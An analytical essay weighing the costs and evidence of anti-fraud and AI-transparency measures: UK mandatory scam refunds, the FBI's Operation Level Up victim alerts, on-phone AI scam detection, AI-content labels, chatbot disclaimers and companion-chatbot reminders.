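A regulator can make banks pay for fraud and let them choose how to prevent it, instead of specifying a warning. UK rules that began on October 7, 2024 require payment firms to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who ignored its warnings or was otherwise too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rules don't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

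Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. Its members returned 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, while firms outside it returned 17%. The new rule therefore put the most pressure on firms that had refunded little before, and it gave all firms a reason to look for criminals among their own account holders.

Frontier Economics collected monthly data from 23 payment firms with 95% of the market, surveyed firms and interviewed 25 organisations. It compared scams from April to December 2023 with those in the first year of the rule. To make the periods comparable, it adjusted for a summer peak in fraud and counted only scams that victims reported within six months. The monthly value of scams was about 21% lower under the rule, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year.

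This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the worst firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by 23% at most. Part of that pattern would appear anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to move back towards the average. But falls that large are hard to attribute to chance alone, and several firms said in interviews that the threat of paying refunds had led them to invest.

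The result also can't show which measures worked. Firms added warnings, but they also improved their monitoring, hired investigators, held more payments and closed criminals' accounts. If most of the benefit came from closing accounts, firms could spare customers many of the extra warnings.

The estimate also covers only part of the fraud. Victims of investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report them, so the data didn't yet include most of these scams from the rule's first year. Banks actually closed more claims in 2025, partly because many of those claims concerned older scams.

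The table shows how Frontier Economics estimated the net benefit. The last two rows add the regulator's 2023 estimate of what extra friction and delays would cost consumers, which Frontier mentioned but left out of its total.

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | 73 |
| Extra costs for payment firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | 18 |
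| Rise in scam payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |
| Friction and delays for consumers | −6 to −25 |
| **Net benefit after friction** | **−29 to 2** |

The final figure is pessimistic because it counts the entire rise in payments to scammers abroad as an effect of the rule. If the rule caused none of that rise, the net benefit after friction would be £10 million to £41 million. Nobody knows how much fraud the rule displaced, and the net benefit depends more on that amount than on the friction. The friction estimate amounts to between half a minute and two and a half minutes per UK adult per year, based on about 55 million adults and a value of £11 an hour for their time.

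The total also leaves out victims' distress, which a refund doesn't remove. Frontier Economics argues that the true benefit is probably larger because AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have increased fraud. That may be right, but consumer losses had already fallen from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023, so they might not have risen.

Consumers gained more clearly than society as a whole. They lost less to scammers and got back a larger share of their losses, 65% instead of 54%. The extra refunds, worth £39 million a year, are a transfer from payment firms to their customers. Firms' total refund bill stayed the same because there was less fraud to refund.

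### Whether refunds make people careless

Somebody who expects a refund has less reason to read a warning. One payment firm complained that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook would no longer bother to check the seller. But Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Firms rejected only about 4% of claims, or 3% by value, because the customer had been too careless.

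That is weak evidence, because firms hadn't recorded such rejections before the rule and some said the standard was too hard to apply. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others rejected none. Repeat claims are slightly better evidence. They had been rising before the rule and didn't rise faster after it.

Few people knew about the refunds, which is the best reason to doubt that they caused much carelessness. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and only about half of recent victims had tried to get their money back. This could change as more people receive refunds. Among consumers who had received one, 53% were confident of getting another, compared with 25% of those who had never been defrauded.

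Firms expect any carelessness among customers to show up first in small purchases. The number of purchase scam payments rose by more than 10% after the rule began, even as total losses fell. But this doesn't prove that customers became careless, because scammers may have switched to smaller sums that banks are less likely to question. Comparing customers who know about the refund with similar customers who don't would be a better test.

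False claims are another risk. Firms confirmed only 0.5% of claims by value as false, but suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter. All of the increase came from a few medium-sized and large firms outside the old voluntary code, so it may reflect problems at those firms.

Banks also bear the cost of refunds, even though many scams start elsewhere. In the UK, 69% of authorised payment fraud cases start on online platforms, accounting for 30% of losses, while 12% start with calls and texts, accounting for 31% of losses. A bank usually learns of a scam only when the customer tries to pay. A platform or phone company could warn the customer earlier, but the UK refund rule gives it no financial reason to.

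## Alerts to people already in contact with a scammer

Police and phone software can sometimes find a victim earlier than a bank can, while the scammer is still messaging or talking to them. If the police or software can tell who is being scammed, their warnings take almost no attention from everyone else.

The FBI sends such warnings to victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. In this scam, someone befriends the victim online and recommends a trading site that the scammers control. The victim buys real cryptocurrency and sends it to the site. The scammers take it at once, but the site displays invented profits, so the victim sends more. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion this way in 2025, more than four-fifths of all reported investment fraud losses.

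### How Operation Level Up finds victims

The FBI and the US Secret Service launched Operation Level Up in January 2024. Investigators "work it backwards" from the money, according to an FBI official quoted in Ward's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (2025). Cryptocurrency payments appear on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows which addresses sent and received money but not who owns them. Investigators combine the ledger with victims' reports and help from cryptocurrency exchanges and social media companies, according to Nextgov's *FBI notified over 4,300 victims of ‘pig butchering’ crypto scams* (2025). One victim's report can reveal an address the scammers use, the ledger shows which other addresses have paid into it, and the exchanges can match those payments to customers.

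Agents then email the victim and follow up by phone. A Baltimore agent who had contacted about 60 victims said in WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling* that he had even phoned people's workplaces. The Butler Eagle reports that the agents first train for a week in how to talk to victims, since most of the people they call believe their investment is doing well.

In 2025, the FBI notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom didn't know they were being defrauded. It estimated that the notifications saved them $225.9 million. It also referred 38 victims to a specialist for suicide intervention, a benefit not included in the dollar figure.

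### How much the calls really save

The estimate works out to about $59,800 per notification, or $76,600 if only the people who were unaware of the scam saved anything. The FBI doesn't seem to have published its method, but another Baltimore agent told WMAR-2 News that the savings were money people "had planned to send to the scammers". This suggests that the FBI relies largely on what victims say they were about to send.

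Some of those plans were definite: one man was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account, and a woman was going to sell her house to invest $500,000. But a few cases like these can raise the average far above what a typical victim saves, and some plans would have failed anyway. A lender might have refused the loan, or the victim might have tried to withdraw the profits and grown suspicious when the site demanded a fee. The 22% who already knew about the scam presumably had less to gain, although FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* notes that victims don't always break off contact even after reporting a scam. The estimate could also be too low for some people, who would have kept paying long after the payment they were planning.

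The programme would be worthwhile even if its savings were greatly overestimated. If each notification took 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, including the tracing and a share of the training, and two hours of the victim's time at $14.50 an hour, it would cost $2,029. These figures are invented, but at that cost the programme would break even if only 3.4% of the claimed savings were real.

The FBI could measure the savings much better than most advisers can. It presumably can't call everyone on the same day, so it could choose at random whom to call first, then compare what those people paid with what people still waiting for a call paid over the same period. The ledger would show many of those payments, and nobody would have to wait longer for a warning than the existing queue requires.

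### The victims it doesn't reach

WMAR-2 News reported roughly 3,200 complaints a month about cryptocurrency investment fraud, so in all of 2025 the FBI notified little more than one month's worth of victims. The claimed savings equal about 3% of that year's reported losses. The true share of victims reached is probably smaller than the complaint count suggests. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 2015 estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. If that rate applied here, there would be about 256,000 victims a year and the FBI would have reached 1.5% of them. People who lose large sums may report more often, which would make the share higher.

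Level Up doesn't seem to be growing much. By April 2026 it had notified almost 9,000 people since its launch and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. In November the Justice Department (2026) quoted the FBI's director as saying that the bureau had warned over 11,000 people and prevented more than $690 million in losses. He credited Operation Blackout, a wider campaign against scam centres, but these totals are close enough to Level Up's April figures that they probably include them. If so, the FBI was still warning only about 300 people a month between April and November.

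The method also works only if the scam is slow and leaves a public trail. A scammer who calls with a cloned voice may have the money within hours, long before an investigator could trace the payment.

### A phone call to a few or a message to everyone

The table compares Level Up with an imagined one-minute message about cryptocurrency investment fraud, sent once a year to all 270 million American adults. It uses the same assumptions about time as before and ignores the cost of producing the message.

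| | Level Up, 2025 | One-minute message to every adult |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 3,780 | 270 million |
| Time it takes them | 7,560 hours | 4.5 million hours |
| Value of their time | $110,000 | $65 million |
| Staff time | $7.6 million | not counted |
| Savings | $225.9 million claimed | $72 million for each 1% of losses prevented |
| Needed to break even | 3.4% of the claimed savings | 0.9% of reported losses |

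The mass message takes about 600 times as much of the public's time. It could still be worth sending, because it would have to prevent less than 1% of the losses to break even, and it would reach people the FBI will never trace. To match Level Up's claimed savings, it would have to prevent about 3%.

Nobody knows whether a message like this prevents even 1%. Bagdoyan reports that 13 federal agencies do some prevention work, such as consumer education. But GAO found that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau don't measure how well their education works, and the FBI disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it do so. The experiment with lessons about investment fraud suggests that most of any benefit would fade within six months.

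Encouraging the public to report scams, even when the money is gone, could directly help the targeted programme. A report may give the FBI an address that leads it to another victim.

### Why a victim may hang up on the FBI

The FBI emailed a woman whom WMAR-2 News calls Karen to say that she was probably being scammed. She thought the email was itself a scam and went on to lose, by her own account, perhaps more than $3 million. That is about 50 times the average amount that the FBI says each notification saves.

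Her suspicion was reasonable. In 2025 the FBI received 32,424 complaints about scammers posing as government officials, more than eight for every victim that Level Up notified. Scammers often target people who have already lost money. In recovery scams, a supposed lawyer or official offers to get the money back. ASIS International reports more than 10,500 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion. In a July 2026 notice, the FBI described AI-generated videos in which one of its senior leaders appears to send victims to a fake complaint website. The FBI also said that the Internet Crime Complaint Center never contacts people directly but that agents from local field offices may, a distinction few people will remember during a call.

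Ward reports that FBI agents offer victims a way to verify the agents' identities, but a scammer can offer one too. It is safer to look up the number of the nearest FBI field office and call it, as WMAR-2 News recommends. Advising people to make that call therefore makes the targeted alert more useful, whereas advising them to ignore anyone who claims to be from the FBI would lead them to ignore the alert too.

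### Software that listens for scams

A phone can warn people before they send a scammer money. Google began testing scam detection for calls on its Pixel phones in the United States in November 2024, added a version for text messages in 2025, and has since extended the feature to other countries. An AI model on the phone checks the conversation for patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee urgently requesting a transfer. If it finds one, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. Google doesn't appear to have published how often the call feature misses scams or interrupts genuine calls, or how much money it has saved.

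Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), researchers in South Korea, published error rates for a similar system in *SCRIPTMIND*. They trained AI models on transcripts of 571 phone scams in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. The models judge whether a conversation is a scam and predict what the scammer will say next. The idea is that someone who reads "he will now ask whether you sold your bank account", and then hears the caller ask exactly that, will stop doubting the warning.

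The best model classified 98% of the test conversations correctly. False alarms made up about 1% of all the conversations, and about half of the conversations were genuine, so the model wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine ones. The same calculation gives about 20% for ChatGPT-4o, which had no special training. The next table applies the best model's error rates to 100,000 calls.

| Share of calls that are scams | Scams caught | Genuine calls flagged | Warnings that are right |
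|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,800 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 980 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |

Software that listens only to unknown callers would be closer to the top row, which is a good reason to exclude calls from family and friends. But the error rates would probably be higher on ordinary calls than in this test. The scams dated from 2015 to 2019 and followed much the same script, and the genuine conversations all involved a police officer summoning somebody to an interview. The test didn't include calls from a bank's real fraud department, which would sound far more like a scammer.

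### One alert in a simulated call

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the warnings affect the listener. Three groups of 30 people heard a simulated scam call in five stages and rated their suspicion at each stage. The first group got no warning, the second got a single alert at stage four, when the caller asked for financial information, and the third saw the model's predictions throughout.

Averaged over the whole call, suspicion was 5.13 with the single alert and 4.73 without it. Dividing the difference by the typical spread of the ratings gives a standardised effect, *d*, of

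d = (5.13 − 4.73) / 1.61 = 0.25

This was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), and Kim and colleagues conclude that a single warning isn't enough to keep people suspicious throughout such a call.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. The margin of error runs from a drop of 0.42 points to a rise of 1.22, so the alert may have done nothing or helped a good deal. If the alert's true effect were 0.25, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. Detecting it four times out of five would have taken about 250 people in each group.

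The average also includes three stages that came before the alert, so the alert couldn't have affected them. The results for each stage look quite different.

| Stage of the call | No warning | Single alert | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake case introduced | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. Victim's alleged involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. Recorded "investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
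| 4. Request for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Before the alert, the first two groups were almost equally suspicious on average. At stage five, the group with the alert was 1.2 points more suspicious (*d* ≈ 0.6). Taken alone, that difference would be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.02), but it is the largest of five possible comparisons, so another experiment would have to confirm it. The predictions had hardly any advantage over the single alert at the last two stages. They may be better earlier in a call, but the differences between the groups in the first three stages could easily be due to chance.

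The experiment also doesn't show whether either kind of warning would save money. It measured suspicion, but a victim has to hang up or refuse to pay. Everyone heard a scam, so the results can't show whether the warnings would have made people equally suspicious of a real prosecutor. The researchers had also told participants that the caller might be a scammer, which left less room for an alert to raise suspicion. But a real scammer could make an alert less effective by responding to it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a caller who answers a warning about fake prosecutors by producing forged court documents.

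### The price in privacy

To catch a rare scam, the software has to analyse many genuine conversations, including calls from doctors and lawyers who never agreed to it. Google's call feature is off by default, plays a beep to tell the other person it is running and, according to Google, keeps the audio on the phone. The system designed by Kim and colleagues also asks for the user's consent and can be switched off. They argue that existing laws would stop police and phone companies from using it for surveillance, but that depends on how strong the laws are and how well they are enforced.

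Keeping the audio on the phone is a better safeguard, because a company can't hand over a recording it never received. But it may cause more false alarms, since a phone can run only a fairly small model. The best model in the Korean test had 10.8 billion parameters, a measure of model size. A model with 2.4 billion, a more realistic size for a phone, missed about as few scams but wrongly flagged around 12% of the genuine conversations, six times as many as the best model. Newer small models have probably narrowed that gap.

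## Labels on AI-generated content and notices in chatbots

Labels on AI-generated content and the small print under a chatbot's answers appear whether or not anything is wrong, unlike scam-detection software, which is meant to interrupt only conversations that look fraudulent. Companies can add these notices cheaply, and laws in Europe, China and some American states now require them in certain cases, so people will see many of them.

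The notices have different purposes, which public debate often runs together.

| Notice | What people learn from it | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| "Made with AI" | How somebody produced a post | Taking an invented scene for a recording of a real one |
| "Misleading" or "False" | That a claim is unreliable | Believing and spreading a falsehood |
| "This chatbot can make mistakes" | That any answer may be wrong | Acting on a wrong answer |
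| "You are talking to a machine" | That no person is replying | Mistaking a program for a person, or growing too attached to it |

Readers can't tell whether a post is true just from knowing that its picture was AI-generated. A charity might use a generated picture to illustrate a correct statistic, and a genuine photograph can be posted with a deliberately false caption.

### What a label does to belief

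*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on news headlines. About 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. People had written half of the headlines and ChatGPT the other half. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how likely they would be to share them. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered the ratings by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for labeling it as false.

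The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made people more doubtful in general but no better at telling true from false. It lowered ratings by only 0.21 points on a six-point accuracy scale. By comparison, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points above false ones when there were no labels.

In a second experiment, with 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi found that the label reduced trust because participants assumed AI had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label had no measurable effect. A label without such an explanation can therefore mislead readers when a journalist has only used AI to tidy a paragraph. The reason given for using AI matters too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people reacted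 better to a generated news image when told that it protected someone's privacy than when told that it saved money. In both cases, they trusted the news organisation less than when it used a photograph.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared label wordings in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. Each of 7,579 Americans saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the label was more sceptical than about 56% of those who saw none, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations (61%) and a "False" label by 0.23 (59%). In the second experiment, a label warning that the image was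 AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 (63%).

The label's wording made more difference to what people said they would do with the post. The "AI-Generated" label barely changed their willingness to share, like or comment on it in either experiment. "Manipulated" and "False" made people less willing to share it in the first experiment, but the effects were smaller and mostly unreliable in the second.

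Every image in these experiments was misleading, so a label that made people doubt everything would have looked like a success. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people that also included true claims. In those experiments, labels on generated images made people less likely to believe and share posts even when the claims were true.

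Stronger wording may not help everywhere. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images. An "AI-generated" label lowered by about 9 points out of 100 users' belief that the pictured event had happened. A "Misleading" label, which also mentioned AI, did no better. To use the stronger label, a platform also has to pay somebody to check the claim, whereas software can sometimes recognise an AI image.

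Other results are less consistent. In two experiments with political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels changed people's beliefs about where an image came from, but not about whether it was true. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made false scientific posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. Most larger experiments, however, have found that labels modestly reduce belief in both.

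### Arguments and fake confessions

A person can doubt a message's author and still find its argument convincing. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned 1,601 Americans to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human expert had written it, or nothing about its author.

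The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their support rose almost exactly as much as that of people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 2.0. Even at the lower end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect.

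*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human author. Those ratings don't measure how far the arguments changed people's minds. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy it described, but did not change support for the policy.

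It isn't obvious that an AI label should weaken a good argument. The case for paying student athletes, for example, is equally strong whoever makes it. But a recorded confession is worthless as evidence if the recording is fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people ignore a video confession after learning that it is fake. They made videos of a fictional local official admitting that he had taken a bribe and a fictional vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat. Each confession had a real version, filmed with an actor, and a deepfake version. Before watching, some participants read either a general warning that deepfakes exist or a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The table shows how many then judged the person guilty based on the video's content.

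| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

Among people who watched the official's video with the confession drowned out by noise, the figure was 10.4%. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Some people did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the remaining influence. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of warned participants who agreed the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

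Wrongly telling people that the official's real confession was a deepfake lowered the share who relied on it by 24 points (second row), more than half the effect of the accurate warning. A mistaken label could therefore help a guilty official.

The groups were small, with 34 to 60 people in each, and the story was fictional. Participants knew almost nothing else about the official, so some may have treated the video as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. But PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result from a study in two countries, where fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even though viewers mostly recognised that something was wrong.

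A larger study supports the main finding. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed British participants a deepfake of a woman who said she had seen a politician drive away from a crash. A specific warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but belief remained higher than among people who never saw the video. When the researchers also introduced the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, the two measures together removed only about half of the video's effect. The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, which few labels on social media do.

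### The posts that have no label

Labels can also affect unlabelled posts. Someone who sees an AI label on a few pictures may assume that the platform has checked the rest. Psychologists call this the implied-truth effect. Pennycook and colleagues found it in 2020 with fact-checkers' labels on false headlines. Unlabelled headlines gained about a third as much credibility as the labelled ones lost.

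The evidence points to a smaller effect for AI labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each person in their labelled groups six AI images, only three of which had labels. Belief in the unlabelled posts rose by 1.9 points out of 100, about a fifth of the drop in belief in labelled posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

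Altay and Gilardi found no reliable effect on unlabelled headlines. Converted to the same 100-point range, the margin of error in their second experiment runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 2.2. The German result is within that margin, so the experiments don't really conflict. People may also draw different conclusions about pictures than about headlines.

Partial labelling could therefore increase trust in AI images overall if platforms label too few of them. If *L* is the share of AI images with a label, the German results imply that

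average change in belief = −9.1 × L + 1.9 × (1 − L)

This is zero when *L* is 17%. Below that, labelling would make the average AI image slightly more believable. If platforms labelled half of all AI images, belief would fall by 3.6 points, well under half of what full coverage would achieve. The calculation assumes that the effect on unlabelled posts is the same at any level of coverage. It may also understate the benefit of labelling, because most of the extra trust in the German experiment seems to have gone to real photographs, where it was warranted. Using the smaller and statistically unreliable gain for AI images alone (1.1 points) lowers the threshold to 11%.

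The platforms don't appear to publish the share of AI posts that they fail to label, but their labeling methods suggest they miss many. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes the main methods. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn ask users to disclose realistic AI content that could mislead people. Platforms usually add labels automatically to content made with their own tools. Several also read C2PA metadata, a signed record of how a file was made and edited, but taking a screenshot removes it. The researchers found no clear evidence that platforms used software to detect AI images that lack this record.

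This system relies heavily on honest users to disclose AI content, but a label makes even their true posts less believable. Scammers have no reason to disclose anything, so *L* is probably close to zero for a fraudulent investment video, and labels on other people's posts could make the scam a point or two more credible. A cloned voice on the phone never has a label. Labels may have other uses, but they are a poor defence against fraud.

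Labels would have another side effect even if platforms applied them correctly to every AI image. Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people and found that labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. People seem to have relied on the label instead of judging the claim. That would make them more likely to believe a post that presents a real photograph of an old flood as today's news.

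Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys. The closest field evidence is a study of Twitter's misinformation labels, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. It found that the labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, though labels that explained the context well could reduce interaction. Platforms could run much better tests by showing a label to a random half of viewers and counting how many people in each group share the post. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that companies that build and distribute AI media must release more data on how labels affect audiences.

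### A disclaimer under every answer

Many chatbots display a permanent reminder that their answers may contain mistakes. The reminder appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. In the formula for browser warnings, *s* and *f* both equal 1, so the share of warnings that are true equals the base rate of mistakes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong. If a man asks it ten questions a day and takes a minute to check each answer, he will spend about 61 hours a year checking, or 20 minutes for every mistake he finds. That is reasonable for the dose of a medicine, but not for the name of an actor. The disclaimer doesn't tell him which answers are worth checking, so he has to decide for himself.

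There is little direct evidence on whether standing disclaimers change how much people rely on wrong answers, but two related experiments are discouraging. Spearing and colleagues describe one in which people read a misleading text written by AI. Warning them that generative AI can make errors did not by itself reduce the text's influence on their reasoning, but it made a later correction more effective, and the warning and correction together eliminated the influence. Clark and Lewandowsky cite another in which warnings did not significantly affect how far people followed an AI model's moral advice.

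The first result suggests a modest use for disclaimers, since people who have learned that chatbots make mistakes may accept a correction more quickly. But someone has to supply the correction, and most private chatbot conversations have no fact-checker.

A small, permanent line would probably do less than the warnings in these experiments because fewer people would notice it. Even in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues, where each person saw a single post, some participants said they missed the label at first. The browser studies also showed that attention falls when people see the same warning repeatedly. A chatbot company could measure the line's effect by hiding it from a random group of users and comparing how often the two groups open the sources behind an answer.

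A notice that appears only when an answer is unusually doubtful, or when a mistake could be dangerous, should work better for the same reason that targeted bank warnings do. But the software would have to detect its own doubtful answers. If it often missed them, the absence of a notice might reassure people, much as the absence of an AI label does.

### Reminding lonely people that nobody is there

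Companion chatbots act as a friend or partner, and some users talk to them for hours. New York requires the companies that run them to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California has a similar rule for users a company knows are minors.

Supporters of reminders plausibly argue that a teenager who knows her companion is a program may lose sight of this three hours into an intense conversation, and that an interruption gives her a chance to stop. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) warned that even a clearly labelled system can lead users to believe it is sentient. That is a good reason to worry about companion chatbots, but also to doubt that another label will solve the problem.

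Linnea Laestadius (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee) and Celeste Campos-Castillo (Michigan State University) have argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* against reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. They doubt that most users are confused about this. Campos-Castillo explains in the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. If so, a reminder repeats what they already know and might even encourage them to confide more.

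The researchers also think the reminders could harm users. Some people who get comfort from a chatbot are sad to know it isn't a person, and a timed reminder could make them think about this when they are most upset. In extreme cases, the researchers warn, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

This opinion article draws on evidence about why people confide in chatbots and how they feel about them, not about what happened to users after they saw a reminder. The researchers mention a young person who died by suicide and whose last message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. That is a serious reason for caution, but a single case can't show that a reminder would have made things worse or that omitting one would have helped.

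The researchers' point about timing is stronger. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* explains that the risk of a reminder probably depends on the conversation. A reminder might distress someone who is talking about being lonely but hardly bother someone in a less emotional conversation, and a fixed three-hour timer doesn't distinguish between the two.

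Michigan State University (2026) reports that both researchers want studies of how reminders should be worded and how they affect emotional dependence. Such a study could randomize the wording and timing, track users' distress and hours of use for several months, and offer help to anyone who became unwell. Until such studies are done, it is unclear whether the rules do more good than harm. The dispute is almost entirely about the reminders' emotional effects, since spending ten seconds on one every day would take only about an hour a year.

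Companies could also make chatbots less human-like by default, as Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* recommends. A chatbot that never claimed to miss its user would create less of an illusion for a notice to correct, though some people would presumably find it less comforting.

### The right to know

Legal duties to label are growing faster than the evidence that labels prevent harm. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake must generally disclose it, and companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Fines for breaking the labelling rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues. These duties were set to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by a year or more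 but did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes. Makers of generators already on the market got a few extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

China's rules go further. Since September 2025 they have required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They also penalise people who remove the labels or put them on human-made work.

Defenders of such laws can say that preventing harm was never the only aim, because people may also have a right to know where something came from, whatever they do with the information. A widow might want to know whether a friend wrote a letter of condolence himself, even if it is lovely either way. Most of Altay and Gilardi's participants wanted platforms to label AI-generated content, although many also expected the labels to make them trust that content less.

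By this standard, the label tested by Gallegos and colleagues worked. Without it, only 31% of participants thought AI had written the message, and 39% thought a person had. With the label, 94.6% knew it was AI. The message changed participants' opinions about student athletes just as much with the label as without it, but that doesn't count against the label if its purpose was to inform them.

A right to know still requires accurate labels. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made people think that humans had been less involved in creating an image whether or not AI had generated it, so a wrong label can misinform people as effectively as a correct one informs them. A missing label can also mislead people who have come to expect one. Altay and Gilardi showed that even a correct label can lead readers to badly overestimate how much AI did.

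The right to know also doesn't determine how prominent a label should be. Someone who sees 50 labelled posts a day and looks at each label for half a second spends two and a half hours a year on them, about eleven times what all reported AI-related fraud would justify at the lower wage. This comparison can't show that labels are a waste of time, because much of what they are meant to protect, such as honest political debate, has no price. But a small tag that people can open for details would respect the same right with less interruption. Meta has moved in this direction by replacing its "Made with AI" label with "AI info", which links to the details.

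The right to know is a strong reason to tell chatbot users at the start that they are talking to a machine, since someone who mistakes a program for a person has been deceived about something basic. It is a much weaker reason to tell them again three hours later, because users who already know learn nothing new from the reminder. The case for repeating the notice therefore depends on whether doing so helps.
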